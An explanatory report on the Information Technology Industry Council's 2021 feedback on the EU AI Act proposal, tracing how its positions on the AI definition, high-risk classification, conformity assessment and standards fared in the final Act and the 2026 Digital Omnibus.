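# ITI's 2021 feedback on the EU AI Act proposal and its later position on foundation models

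## ITI and the proposal it answered

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association of technology companies, with its head office in Washington and a second office in Brussels. On 6 August 2021 it sent the European Commission its feedback (the submission) on the draft Artificial Intelligence Act, COM(2021) 206 (the 2021 proposal), which the Commission had published on 21 April. At that point the Commission's text was the only version. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states, spent three years amending it, and it became law in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act.

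### The association

ITI dates back to 1916. In papers for Brazil's Senate, which was preparing its own AI law, ITI (2022) counted 80 members, including internet and e-commerce companies, makers of network equipment, hardware and software companies, and consumer electronics firms. ITI (2021) described its membership similarly, but also listed semiconductor companies, in a letter of 8 September 2021 to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was then working on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. ITI wrote in the letter that many of its members both develop and use AI systems. The best-known members are large American companies. Inside Privacy's *Information Technology Industry Council Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a report from October 2017, names Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft.

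ITI opened its Brussels office that same month, although it had been in the EU's register of lobbyists since January 2015, according to LobbyFacts' *ITI*, a profile based on the register. It hired Guido Lobrano to set up the office, according to the Benton Institute's *DC tech trade association staffs up in Europe*. For the twelve months to November 2023, ITI declared EU lobbying costs of between €600,000 and €699,999 and twelve lobbyists, equivalent to six full-time posts. These figures date from two years after the submission, so they give only a rough idea of ITI's size in Brussels when it wrote.

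By August 2021 ITI had talked to the Commission about AI several times. LobbyFacts lists a meeting on AI and data strategy in January 2020 with the cabinet, or personal staff, of Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager. Three more followed in February 2021, two months before the proposal came out, with Vice-President Věra Jourová, Vestager's cabinet and the cabinet of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. All three also covered the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the two big platform laws then under negotiation. The next listed meeting that mentions AI was in October 2022. But the list covers only commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general, and the Commission does not routinely publish meetings with more junior staff, so ITI may have met the officials who handled the file in the meantime.

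### The 2021 proposal

Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) described the proposal as the world's first legal framework for AI. The proposal's basic idea was to regulate AI according to what people use it for. ITI's slides for the Brazilian senators fairly summarize the proposal as having four levels of risk.

Prohibited practices were at the top. The Commission wanted to ban systems that manipulate people, or exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, in ways likely to harm them. It also wanted to ban social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by the police in public places.

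Next came high-risk systems, which had to meet detailed requirements because of their use. Some were safety components of products that EU law already regulated, such as medical devices. The others appeared in Annex III, a list of uses that includes hiring and credit scoring. The Next Web (2021), drawing on a think tank's study, listed what the companies behind such systems would have to do:

- build a quality management system and keep detailed technical documentation
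- carry out a conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements before anyone sells or uses it
- register the system in an EU database
- monitor it once it was on the market, and update the documentation and the assessment after any substantial change
- cooperate with the market surveillance authorities

High-risk systems had to be accurate, robust, secure and open to human oversight. Some needed a conformity assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state. Companies could also follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that create a legal presumption of compliance.

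A third group of systems carried only transparency duties. For instance, people had to be able to tell when they were dealing with a chatbot, and whoever published a deepfake had to disclose that it was artificial. All other uses of AI faced no new obligations, though Article 69 encouraged companies to draw up voluntary codes of conduct for them.

The proposal divided these duties between providers and users, with most falling on providers. A provider was anyone who developed an AI system, or had it developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. A user was anyone who used an AI system in their professional work. A bank that scored loan applicants with purchased software was therefore a user, but the applicants were not. The AI Act later replaced "user" with the clearer term "deployer". Users of high-risk systems had to follow the instructions, monitor the system's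 performance and keep its logs. Under Article 28, a user who changed the purpose of a high-risk system or substantially modified it became its provider, and the original provider no longer counted as one.

The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reprints Article 2 of the proposal alongside comments from the Italian government. The article covered users in the EU and providers who put systems on the EU market, including providers based outside the EU. An American company selling AI software to European customers was therefore a provider on the same terms as a European one.

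Article 71 set maximum fines of €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, for prohibited practices and for breaking the rules on the data used to build high-risk systems. The maximum was €20 million or 4% for most other breaches, and €10 million or 2% for giving the authorities false or incomplete information. For ITI's largest members, the percentages determined the maximum, since 6% of a €100 billion turnover is €6 billion.

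ITI thus spoke for companies that the law would mostly regulate as providers, often because they sell software, cloud services and models that their customers build into something else. ITI described the resulting difficulty to the Brazilian senators with an example. A developer makes a small improvement to an image-recognition framework, and others then use the framework for anything from trivial applications to finding tumours in MRI scans. The developer may never learn that the work ended up in a high-risk system. ITI was arguing there against strict liability for damage, but the 2021 proposal raised much the same problem. A provider's obligations depended on the system's purpose, which a supplier of general tools often does not know. If the law treated the supplier as the provider, the duties would fall on a company that could not see how its tool was used. But a customer given all the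 duties might know nothing about how the tool was trained or tested.

### The feedback round

The Commission collects comments on its plans at several stages of lawmaking through a website called "Have your say". Anyone may comment, including private citizens and foreign governments, and the Commission publishes the comments. In 2020 it consulted the public on a white paper outlining its early ideas on AI. The consultation drew 1,215 contributions, 352 of them from companies and business associations, according to the explanatory memorandum of the 2021 proposal.

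ITI answered a later round, held after the Commission had adopted its text and sent it to Parliament and the Council. At that stage the Commission summarises the replies and passes them on. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CIPL Responds to the EU Commission’s Consultation on the Draft AI Act* (2021) explained that the feedback would feed into the discussions between the institutions. Respondents who wanted an article changed were therefore, in effect, writing for members of Parliament and national officials as much as for the Commission. A Council working party separately asked national governments for line-by-line comments on the first 29 articles and the first four annexes by 26 October 2021.

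*Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021) dates the opening of the consultation to 21 April 2021, the day of the proposal. An early notice gave 28 June as the closing date, but the consultation ended on 6 August, the date given in *EU proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a listing by the ICO, the British data protection regulator. The Commission usually keeps such consultations open until it has translated a proposal into all the EU's official languages, which probably explains the extra weeks.

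It received 304 replies, according to a legal note on JD Supra. Several business groups dated their papers 6 August, the last day allowed, including ITI, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) and DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a Brussels association of technology companies. Each association made its own arguments, even where they had members in common. Replies also came from outside business. EDRi (2021), a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the proposal but doubted that it protected fundamental rights well enough. Clarke and colleagues, writing as academic researchers, supported the aim of trustworthy and safe AI and sent suggestions.

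### The submission

ITI's paper is titled "ITI Views on the European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal", and its file name on ITI's website includes the date 6 August 2021. No copy was available to consult, so this report cannot confirm the paper's length, structure or exact wording. It takes ITI's positions from other papers in which the association described or repeated them.

The letter to NIST, written a month after the submission, is the closest to it in time. In the letter, ITI summed up one request from the submission, that the EU should rely on voluntary international standards, which industry develops by consensus, as the technical basis for its rules. ITI raised this with an American agency because, it argued, if the EU wrote its own technical specifications instead, NIST would have to consider what they meant for the American framework. This is the only request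 that can be traced to the submission with certainty.

The papers for Brazil's Senate, from June 2022, cover much more ground but date their points less precisely. ITI called itself "generally supportive" of the European approach, because it applied conformity assessment only to high-risk uses. It then named six subjects on which it still had concerns and had offered recommendations:

- the definition of AI
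- the criteria for classifying a system as high-risk
- the inclusion of general-purpose software
- risk-management measures
- standardisation and conformity assessment
- enforcement

This list came ten months after the submission, and the text under negotiation had changed in the meantime. For example, the 2021 proposal had no article on general-purpose software, and the Council circulated a first draft of one only in November 2021. ITI may have raised the subject in August, as a concern about who counted as the provider, or only later, in response to the Council's draft.

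The Brazilian papers show what ITI had asked for on two smaller matters. Article 10(5) of the proposal allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, where this was "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. To check whether a hiring tool treats one group worse than another, a developer generally needs to know who belongs to which group, and data protection law restricts that information. ITI had encouraged the Commission to spell out when such processing was strictly necessary, and had suggested an explicit legal basis for it in the regulation. Because ITI addressed this to the Commission, it probably comes from the submission. The second matter was the voluntary codes of conduct for systems below the high-risk level, which ITI also wanted to be based on international standards.

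ITI's Global AI Policy Recommendations, published in March 2021 for governments worldwide, advised them to regulate only "where absolutely necessary" and to look first for gaps in existing law. It argued that laws specific to AI would go against technological neutrality and soon become obsolete. A month later, the Commission proposed a law specific to AI. ITI's support for the European approach was therefore support for how the Commission had limited the law's reach, though ITI would have preferred to start with the rules already in force. ITI did not withdraw its earlier advice, and in June 2022 it attached the same recommendations to its papers for Brazil.

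## August 2021: the definition of AI and the high-risk list

ITI wanted to narrow both the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) and the high-risk category in Article 6 and Annex III. Together, these determined whether a company had to meet the proposal's detailed requirements.

### The definition in the 2021 proposal

Article 3(1) defined an AI system as software developed with at least one of the techniques in Annex I. The software also had to generate outputs "such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people had set, and those outputs had to influence its surroundings.

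Annex I listed three groups of techniques:

- machine learning, in which a system works out how to behave from data or from trial and error
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that people have written down
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

Almost all software produces some output that influences something, so the definition's limits depended mostly on Annex I. Its group of statistical and search methods covered much that most people wouldn't call AI, such as fitting a straight line to sales figures or planning a route. As Stanford HAI noted, the Commission could also amend the definition later. Article 4 let it add techniques to Annex I as technology developed.

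DIGITALEUROPE also thought the definition too broad. ITI explained its own objection most fully in its 2022 papers for Brazil. It argued that many kinds of software make decisions, but modern AI learns how to make them, which raises new questions about fairness and accountability. A definition that ignored this difference would cover software that raises no such questions, or that other laws already regulate heavily. In its March 2021 recommendations, ITI gave the examples of flight control and pacemakers, which have long run on conventional software that follows predictable rules. ITI also warned Brazil against listing technical details, which would soon be out of date.

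ITI preferred the 2019 definition of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, with varying levels of autonomy. A shared definition would make it easier for different countries' rules to work together, which matters to companies that sell the same product in many countries.

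ITI told the Brazilians that it had proposed a new wording for Article 3(1), but did not name the paper containing the proposal. The wording defined an AI system as software that "uses models developed with the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I". The software would make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for a purpose defined by people, and would be designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy.

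This wording does not achieve what ITI argued for. It keeps Annex I, including expert systems and statistics, and does not require the software to learn. The OECD's 2019 definition does not mention learning either, although ITI said it focused on learning systems. The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" sets no minimum. The word "models" might exclude some ordinary code, but ITI did not define it. ITI narrowed the definition most clearly in the outputs, by leaving out "content" and turning an open list of examples into a closed one. This would have made it harder to argue that a program for writing text or drawing pictures was an AI system.

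### A CV-sorting tool with fixed rules

Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for one job and uses a program to sort them. The program rejects anyone without a degree. It gives the others two points for each year of relevant experience and subtracts five for any employment gap longer than six months. A recruiter then looks at the 30 highest-scoring applicants. The personnel department wrote all these rules, and none were learned from data.

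A woman with eight years' experience who took ten months off to care for a child scores 16 minus 5, or 11. A man with six years' experience and no gap scores 12. If the cut-off falls between the two scores, the recruiter never sees her application.

This tool clearly meets most of the 2021 definition, because it is software that produces recommendations or decisions for an objective the employer has set. The only doubt is whether it uses a technique listed in Annex I. If the program stores the rules in a knowledge base and applies them with an inference engine, it is an expert system, which is on the list. If a programmer wrote the same rules as a few lines of ordinary code, the seller could argue that the tool used no listed technique. A regulator could reply that it still applies logic to human-encoded knowledge. A cautious seller would have assumed that the tool was an AI system.

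The result is less certain under ITI's wording, because the seller could also argue that a points table is not a "model". Under ITI's argument, the tool clearly falls outside the definition. In the Brazilian papers, ITI gave judging job applications as an example of what learning systems do, in contrast to software with hard-coded rules.

### How a system became high-risk

Article 6 set out the two routes into the high-risk group. Safety components and regulated products qualified only if the EU product laws listed in Annex II already required an independent check. Annex III divided its uses into eight areas:

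- biometric identification and categorisation of people
- the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment, the management of workers and access to self-employment
- access to essential private services and to public services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

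Only the uses listed under each heading were high-risk. The employment entry covered recruitment, including advertising vacancies, screening or filtering applications and evaluating candidates, but not payroll software. The CV tool was therefore high-risk if it was an AI system. The 2021 proposal gave providers no way to show that a listed system was harmless.

Article 7 allowed the Commission to add uses to the list, but not remove them, through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. A new use had to fall within one of the eight areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission had to consider, among other things, how widely people used the system, how many it could harm, whether they could avoid it and whether the harm was reversible.

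ITI's papers from this period propose a general test for high risk but do not name entries to delete from the list. In its March 2021 recommendations, ITI considered an AI decision high-risk if a bad outcome could have "a significant impact on people", especially on their health, safety, freedom or human rights, or through discrimination. It warned that classifying by sector could make the categories too broad. ITI said governments should also consider the specific use, the system's complexity, the probability of the worst case, and how widespread and irreversible the harm would be.

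Several of these factors resemble the criteria in Article 7. But the Commission would apply those criteria only when adding uses to the list, while ITI's test would also have applied to uses already on it. ITI explained in its letter to NIST that the same algorithm can carry very different risks in different applications, so it wanted any risk assessment to depend on context. Guido Lobrano of ITI's Brussels office had made a related complaint on the day the proposal came out. He wrote in *AI rules must help increase public trust* (2021) that opinions about how governments should eliminate every possible risk dominated the debate on AI.

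ITI did not deny that recruitment could be risky. Its March 2021 recommendations contrasted applications in human resources with automated baggage handling at airports, which ITI said posed no risk to fundamental rights. The letter to NIST cited another risk to society, a system that denies a mortgage application because of specific attributes of the applicant. Hiring and credit scoring were in Annex III, so ITI and the Commission had similar views on these two entries.

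Insurance Europe's later *Joint industry statement on the EU AI Act*, which ITI co-signed while Parliament was still working out its position, was just as general. It asked for Annex III to include only "truly high-risk" uses, and for a definition of AI in line with the OECD's that left out "non-AI tools". Other business groups were more specific. For example, *EU AI Act* (2023), by the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan, asked negotiators to limit Annex III's employment entry to uses that were actually high-risk.

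The March 2021 recommendations advised governments to define high risk "in close consultation with industry and other stakeholders", and to decide what role developers and users should play in judging it. The Brazilian papers added that later changes to the rules should be made at certain intervals, after consultation with industry bodies and AI developers and deployers. The 2021 proposal provided for less consultation. A recital, part of the law's explanatory introduction, mentioned appropriate consultations, including with experts, but no article gave industry a say before the Commission added a use to the high-risk list.

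### The case for a wider law

Clarke and colleagues, who wrote from Cambridge, and EDRi worried instead that the list would be too short or too rigid. EDRi wanted the law to be "future proof" and asked whether it dealt with the broader structural and political effects of AI. Rigidity was a concern because, under Article 7, the Commission could not add a system outside the eight areas without a change in the law, however much harm the system caused. For example, it could not have added a system that sets a different price for each customer of an online shop.

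The disagreement was more about the list's limits than its contents. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that published Clarke and colleagues' submission, later recommended Annex III to NIST, the US standards agency. In its *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, CSER said the eight areas clearly identified where companies would need additional guidance.

The critics also disagreed with ITI about whom to listen to. AlgorithmWatch's *Draft AI Act*, a summary of its reply to the consultation, urged Parliament and the member states to rethink the risk-based approach and focus on affected communities. The "other stakeholders" in ITI's March 2021 advice could include these communities, but its advice to Brazil on later changes mentioned only industry bodies and those who develop or deploy AI. It did not mention people harmed by a tool, such as the woman with the ten-month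 gap.

The CV tool can test the argument for a broad definition, but not whether the list was too short, because recruitment was already on it. A model trained on a company's past hiring decisions may mark applicants down for career breaks. The fixed-rule tool does this by design. If the law covers only the trained model, an employer can escape it by using the cruder tool, and the applicant is no better off.

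Even some critics of the definition accepted this point. In the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), seven national AI associations called the definition too broad because it could cover almost any software. But they also wanted the duties to apply to techniques outside AI that have an equivalent effect. That would have solved the problem of the CV tool, but it would also have turned a law on AI into a law on automated decisions in general.

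ITI's side has two good replies. First, other laws already protect the applicant. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and EU equality law can prohibit a hiring rule that disadvantages women without good reason. Second, a regulator can read the fixed rule and see the five-point penalty, while a trained model may spread the same penalty over thousands of numbers, so extra testing and documentation are more useful for the model.

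But a rejected applicant rarely sees the rules, and she has to suspect discrimination before she can complain. The 2021 proposal would have required the provider to document and test the system before selling it. ITI's argument is a better case for lighter technical duties on simple tools than for exempting those tools altogether.

### The definition in the AI Act

Criticism of the original definition led Parliament to work on a narrower one, according to Deloitte's *Defining AI under the EU AI Act*. The Council dropped the statistical group in its 2022 text but kept machine learning and logic-based approaches. Parliament deleted the list of techniques and took most of its 2023 wording from the OECD. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the negotiators followed the new version closely.

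| | 2021 proposal | ITI's wording | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | software | software that uses models | machine-based system |
| Technique | at least one from Annex I | those in Annex I | no list, but the system must infer how to generate its outputs |
| Objectives | set by people | a purpose set by people | explicit or implicit |
| Outputs | content, predictions, recommendations, decisions and similar outputs | predictions, recommendations or decisions | same four examples as in 2021 |
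| Autonomy | no mention | varying levels | varying levels |
| Learning | not required | not required | possible after deployment, but not required |

The AI Act almost fully meets ITI's main request, alignment with the OECD. It also refers to autonomy and omits the list of techniques, which ITI's own wording had kept. But it is broader than ITI's proposal because it also covers systems with implicit objectives and keeps "content" among the outputs, as the OECD's revised definition does.

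ITI's argument about learning succeeded only in part. The key word in the new definition is "infer". According to Recital 12, the definition should not cover systems that only follow rules written by people to carry out operations automatically. But it also lists logic- and knowledge-based approaches among the techniques that enable inference, so a system can qualify without learning from data.

The Commission tried to clarify the boundary in non-binding guidelines published in February 2025. They exclude basic data processing from the definition, such as a database that sorts or filters records by fixed criteria, as well as some simple statistical predictions. But they treat early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, because these reason from knowledge that experts have encoded.

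The CV tool written as ordinary code now falls outside the AI Act because it filters records by fixed criteria and people wrote all its rules. ITI's argument supported this result, and defenders of a broad definition feared it. The tool's status is less clear if the seller builds it as an expert system with an inference engine. People wrote those rules too, but under the guidelines such an engine can infer. Two tools that reject the same applicants for the same reasons could therefore have different legal status.

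### The exemption for listed systems

The AI Act kept the eight areas and both routes into the high-risk group, though the product laws moved from Annex II to Annex I. The legislators narrowed some Annex III entries and added others. The recruitment entry now covers only targeted job advertisements rather than all job advertisements, but still includes the analysis and filtering of applications. The new entries include the pricing of life and health insurance.

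The larger change is Article 6(3), which lets a provider show that a listed system is not high-risk. It grew out of the Council's proposal to exempt systems whose output was purely accessory to a decision and Parliament's proposal to count a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), a paper on how the rules would work in industry, welcomed the Council's exception but said Parliament's "significant risk" needed further clarification, especially for manufacturing.

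The final text tries to provide it. A system on the list escapes the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
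- prepare for an assessment that falls under one of the uses in Annex III

However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how well they will do a job. A CV tool that uses a trained model to rank applicants profiles them, so it does not qualify for the exemption, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. An AI tool that only finds duplicate applications or puts CVs into a standard format probably does qualify.

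DOT Europe (2023), an association of internet companies, objected to the profiling rule during the negotiations. It wanted profiling to count as high-risk only when it had significant legal effects on individuals. That might have exempted many CV tools, because someone left off a shortlist can lose the chance of a job without any clear change in their legal position.

Article 6(3) only partly meets ITI's request for a test based on significant effects on people, because the profiling rule overrides that test. The Act more fully meets ITI's wish to give developers a role in judging risk, since the provider decides whether the exemption applies and must document its reasons. Whether the provider should also have to register the system became a separate dispute.

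Companies have had little help in making that judgement. The AI Act gave the Commission until February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples, but they were still a draft when DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, commented on them in July. *Artificial intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, advises businesses with recruitment systems to check the systems' likely classification under these guidelines. However, the Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed the Annex III rules to December 2027.

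Article 7 now lets the Commission modify or remove uses as well as add them, but new uses must still belong to one of the eight areas, so the critics' complaint about rigidity still applies. Before any change, the Commission must consult experts named by the member states. It can also seek advice from an advisory forum that includes industry, civil society and academics. This partly meets ITI's recommendation, although the Commission has no specific duty to consult industry before it adds a use.

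The Commission must also assess every year whether Annex III needs amending, which matches ITI's advice to review the rules periodically. In 2025 the Commission asked the public whether the annex needed changes, as part of a wider consultation on high-risk systems. AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk*, a reply from an association of banks and other financial firms, reproduces the questionnaire, which also covered the list of prohibited practices.

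## August 2021: conformity assessment and technical standards

ITI liked that the 2021 proposal let most providers of high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Most of its criticism concerned the technical standards that providers would measure their systems against.

### How a high-risk system reached the market

The procedure in Article 43 depended on the kind of system. In seven of the eight areas of Annex III, including employment and education, providers used "internal control", with no outside body involved. The provider had to:

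1. check that its quality management system met the law's requirements
2. examine the technical documentation to see whether the system met the rules on data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and so on
3. check that the system's design, development and planned monitoring after sale matched the documentation

The AI Act has the same steps, in *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*.

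The provider then signed a declaration of conformity, added the CE mark also used on toys and electrical goods, and registered the system in the EU database. After that, it could sell the system in every member state without anyone's prior approval, though authorities could demand the documentation later.

AI in products such as medical devices followed the procedure in the product's own law. If a notified body already had to check the device, it checked compliance with the AI requirements at the same time.

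The eighth area was biometric identification, where some systems needed a notified body.

### A face-identification system on both routes

Suppose a company sells a system that compares the faces of people entering a stadium with photographs of 2,000 banned supporters and alerts a steward when a face resembles one of them. Article 43 concerned only how the company could put the system on the market, while data protection law governs whether the stadium may use it.

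If harmonised standards covered all the requirements and the company followed them in full, it could choose internal control. Its own staff would measure how often the system mistook one person for another, and whether these errors were more common for some groups than others. They would also check that two people could confirm each match before anyone acted on it, as the proposal required for remote biometric identification. The company would then sign the declaration and start selling the system.

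If there were no such standards, or the company followed them only in part, it would have to go to a notified body, which would audit its quality management and examine the documentation. The body could inspect the training and test data, run its own tests and, where necessary, ask for the source code. If the training data did not meet the requirements, the company would have to retrain the system before applying again. If the company passed, it would receive a certificate valid for up to five years and be audited regularly.

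The company could choose its notified body, unless the customer was a police, immigration or asylum authority. In those cases a public body, in practice usually a data protection authority, acted as the notified body (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*).

The need for an outside check therefore depended on the state of the standards as well as on the risk. A system that needed a notified body could avoid one once the standards were ready, even if its error rate had not changed.

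### Harmonised standards and common specifications

Article 40 created the presumption of compliance for providers that followed harmonised standards. The Commission requests these standards from European standards organisations, mainly two private bodies, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC. The technology law scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called these two arguably the most important actors in the proposal, although its text never mentions them. Standards can be very specific. Toy safety law has separate ones for trampolines and chemistry sets, so a standard for face identification might specify how to measure false matches.

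Standards were formally voluntary, but a provider that chose its own way to comply faced a greater legal risk and still had to take relevant standards into account in its risk management.

Article 41 let the Commission write "common specifications" if there were no harmonised standards or it considered them insufficient. Complying with these created the same presumption of conformity as complying with harmonised standards, but a provider that did not follow the specifications had to show that its own solution was at least equivalent.

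### ITI's position

In August 2021, the same month as its submission, ITI also discussed both articles of the AI Act proposal in its reply to the Commission's roadmap for a new standardisation strategy. ITI praised EU product law for relying broadly on self-assessment, which it said had brought new technology to market "quickly and safely".

ITI was less happy with the rules on third-party checks. EU product law generally requires a notified body to be established in the EU. The 2021 proposal also admitted bodies from countries that had an agreement with the EU, but ITI recommended accepting results from accredited laboratories elsewhere without waiting for governments to negotiate. It also recommended relying on existing international schemes in which such bodies review each other's work. If the stadium company were based in California, it could then have used tests done there.

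ITI objected that Article 41 would let the Commission write common specifications outside the open, consensus-based process that produces standards, leaving little room for international experts. It also worried about delays in producing standards. In the James Elliott case of 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. According to ITI, the Commission had since supervised their drafting more closely, and its consultants often intervened late and in a "seemingly arbitrary manner". Manufacturers of radio equipment had already struggled to comply with a new law because the standards were missing. ITI warned that the problem could be worse for AI, where standards were at an earlier stage.

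A month later, ITI wrote in its letter to NIST that some provisions seemed to indicate "an exclusive reliance on harmonized European standards". The submission's request for international standards covered AI management and governance as well as technical matters.

"Exclusive" is too strong, since a provider could comply without following any standard. CEN and CENELEC can also adopt international standards as European ones, as ITI itself noted in the roadmap paper. But ITI had a practical point, because a company that sells the same product in Europe, America and Japan could have to test it a second time against a separate European standard, which would cost more than testing once against a shared one.

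ITI and nine other organisations signed the *Joint Letter on the European Commission's Proposal for an AI Act* (2021) on 4 October. They wanted the Act to build on data protection and product safety rules that AI systems already had to meet, and warned that companies could otherwise face conflicting obligations. They also wanted authorities to apply the Act uniformly across countries and sectors.

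The proposal required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which the signatories called impossible. They suggested "best efforts" or industry standards instead. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius read the requirement less strictly, because under a recital the data needed only to be "sufficiently" free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The signatories also called it disproportionate to make companies reveal source code to market surveillance authorities.

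### The case for outside checks

Consumer groups wanted nearly the opposite of what ITI wanted. *Regulating AI to Protect the Consumer* (2021), by the federation of European consumer organisations BEUC, objected that the proposal relied on companies' "own unvetted assessment". It called for third-party assessment of all high-risk systems and self-assessment only for the rest, and for providers to send the results to the authorities before putting a system on the market.

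BEUC accepted harmonised standards for technical matters but not for legal principles or fundamental rights. For example, it did not think a standard should determine which kinds of bias the law prohibits. This distinction is difficult to make. A standard for the stadium system might set the largest acceptable difference in error rates between men and women, but choosing that number means deciding how much unequal treatment is tolerable.

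Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that even technical safety standards involve such choices, and that the real rule-making would probably happen in the standards bodies. Consumer organisations have few resources to take part in these bodies, and most groups affected by AI have no experience of the process. Parliament cannot veto the standards, which usually cost a few hundred euros each to buy. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also saw a constitutional risk, because EU law limits how far the Commission may delegate rule-making to private bodies.

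ITI agreed with part of this analysis. In the roadmap paper, it quoted legal scholars who said that companies find it difficult to comply without harmonised standards, which makes the standards nearly binding in practice. ITI concluded that more international standards should count towards compliance, while the critics concluded that the public should have more control. Neither proposal solves the other side's problem, since the European Parliament has even less influence over an international standards committee than over CEN.

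The main reply to BEUC is that self-assessment is normal in EU product law. The EU's 2008 framework for product legislation describes the manufacturer as best placed to do the assessment because it knows the design and production process in detail. CIPL (2021), a data policy think tank, defended self-assessment as already proven in the EU market. DIGITALEUROPE noted that product law uses both self-assessment and third-party checks.

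This shows that the Commission's approach was conventional, but not that it suited AI. A toy maker can test its product against detailed standards that have existed for years. In 2021, no such standards existed for a CV-sorting tool, so its provider would have had to judge its own compliance against broad legal phrases. People are also more likely to notice a faulty toy than a discriminatory hiring tool. The better argument for self-assessment was that there were too few qualified assessors, so many high-risk systems would have had to wait if all of them had needed a notified body from the first day.

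### What the AI Act kept and changed

The AI Act kept the basic structure of Article 43. *Recital 125* justifies this largely by professional certifiers' experience in product safety, so the law limits third-party checks of other high-risk systems "at least in an initial phase". BEUC's main request therefore failed, although the Commission can later extend these checks to the other seven areas, as it could have done under the 2021 proposal. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* has since repeated the call for independent audits of high-risk systems.

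The biometric area now also includes emotion recognition and systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics, so providers of these systems need a notified body too if they do not fully follow harmonised standards or common specifications.

ITI got more of what it asked for on Article 41. The Commission must now request a standard before it can write common specifications, and it can write them only if the standards bodies refuse the request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. It must withdraw them once a suitable standard is available. Under Article 40, those who draft the standards must also take account of international ones, provided these are consistent with EU values, fundamental rights and interests. This is weaker than ITI's request, because an international standard still gives no presumption of compliance unless it becomes a harmonised European one.

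The October 2021 signatories also got some of what they wanted. Training data must now be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible". A notified body can no longer demand source code, though it can ask for access to the trained model if other checks have failed. Market surveillance authorities can still obtain source code, but only if testing and documentation are not enough.

### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus on AI

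The Commission formally requested the standards in May 2023, a year before the AI Act became law, and CEN and CENELEC accepted, according to the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. In 2021 the Commission had expected the first standards to be ready in 2024 or 2025, but they were not ready in either year.

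Using more international standards, as ITI had advised, would not have provided every standard the Act needs. The European Commission says that it prefers international standards where they fit, but that ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known standard for managing AI, does not meet the Act's needs. That standard describes how an organisation should manage its AI, whereas the Act deals with the risks a particular system poses to people's health, safety or rights. A company can be well managed by its own measures and still sell a face-identification system that makes too many mistakes.

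The dispute over private rule-making also continued. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry into the transparency of the AI standards. The European Commission had to explain how it ensured accountability.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone them in the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its stated reasons included the missing standards and delays in designating national authorities and conformity assessment bodies.

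These delays affected providers differently. Without a standard, the seller of a CV-sorting tool could still assess it itself, though with less certainty about the result. The stadium company needed a notified body if there were no standards or common specifications. If no notified body was available, it had no legal way to put a new system on the market.

The Commission wanted to link the new starting dates to the availability of standards and other support, with a final deadline in case these never came. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The law they adopted in June 2026 applies the rules from December 2027 to stand-alone systems (the uses in Annex III) and from August 2028 to systems built into products. ITI's 2021 warning about missing standards had proved correct. But its complaint about common specifications is in some tension with that warning, because Article 41 provided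 for them to fill this kind of gap.

### The joint statement of April 2026

ITI and 14 other associations issued the *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on 10 April, after Parliament and the Council had adopted their positions but before they had agreed on a text. The signatories supported the fixed dates and asked for several other changes.

| Subject | Joint statement | Adopted law |
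|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules | fixed dates | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Product laws in Annex I | move all of Section A to Section B | moved machinery only |
| Systems exempted from the high-risk rules | no registration | registration remains |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 12 extra months, for new systems too | until December 2026, for existing systems only |
| AI that creates sexual images of people without consent | supported a ban | banned |

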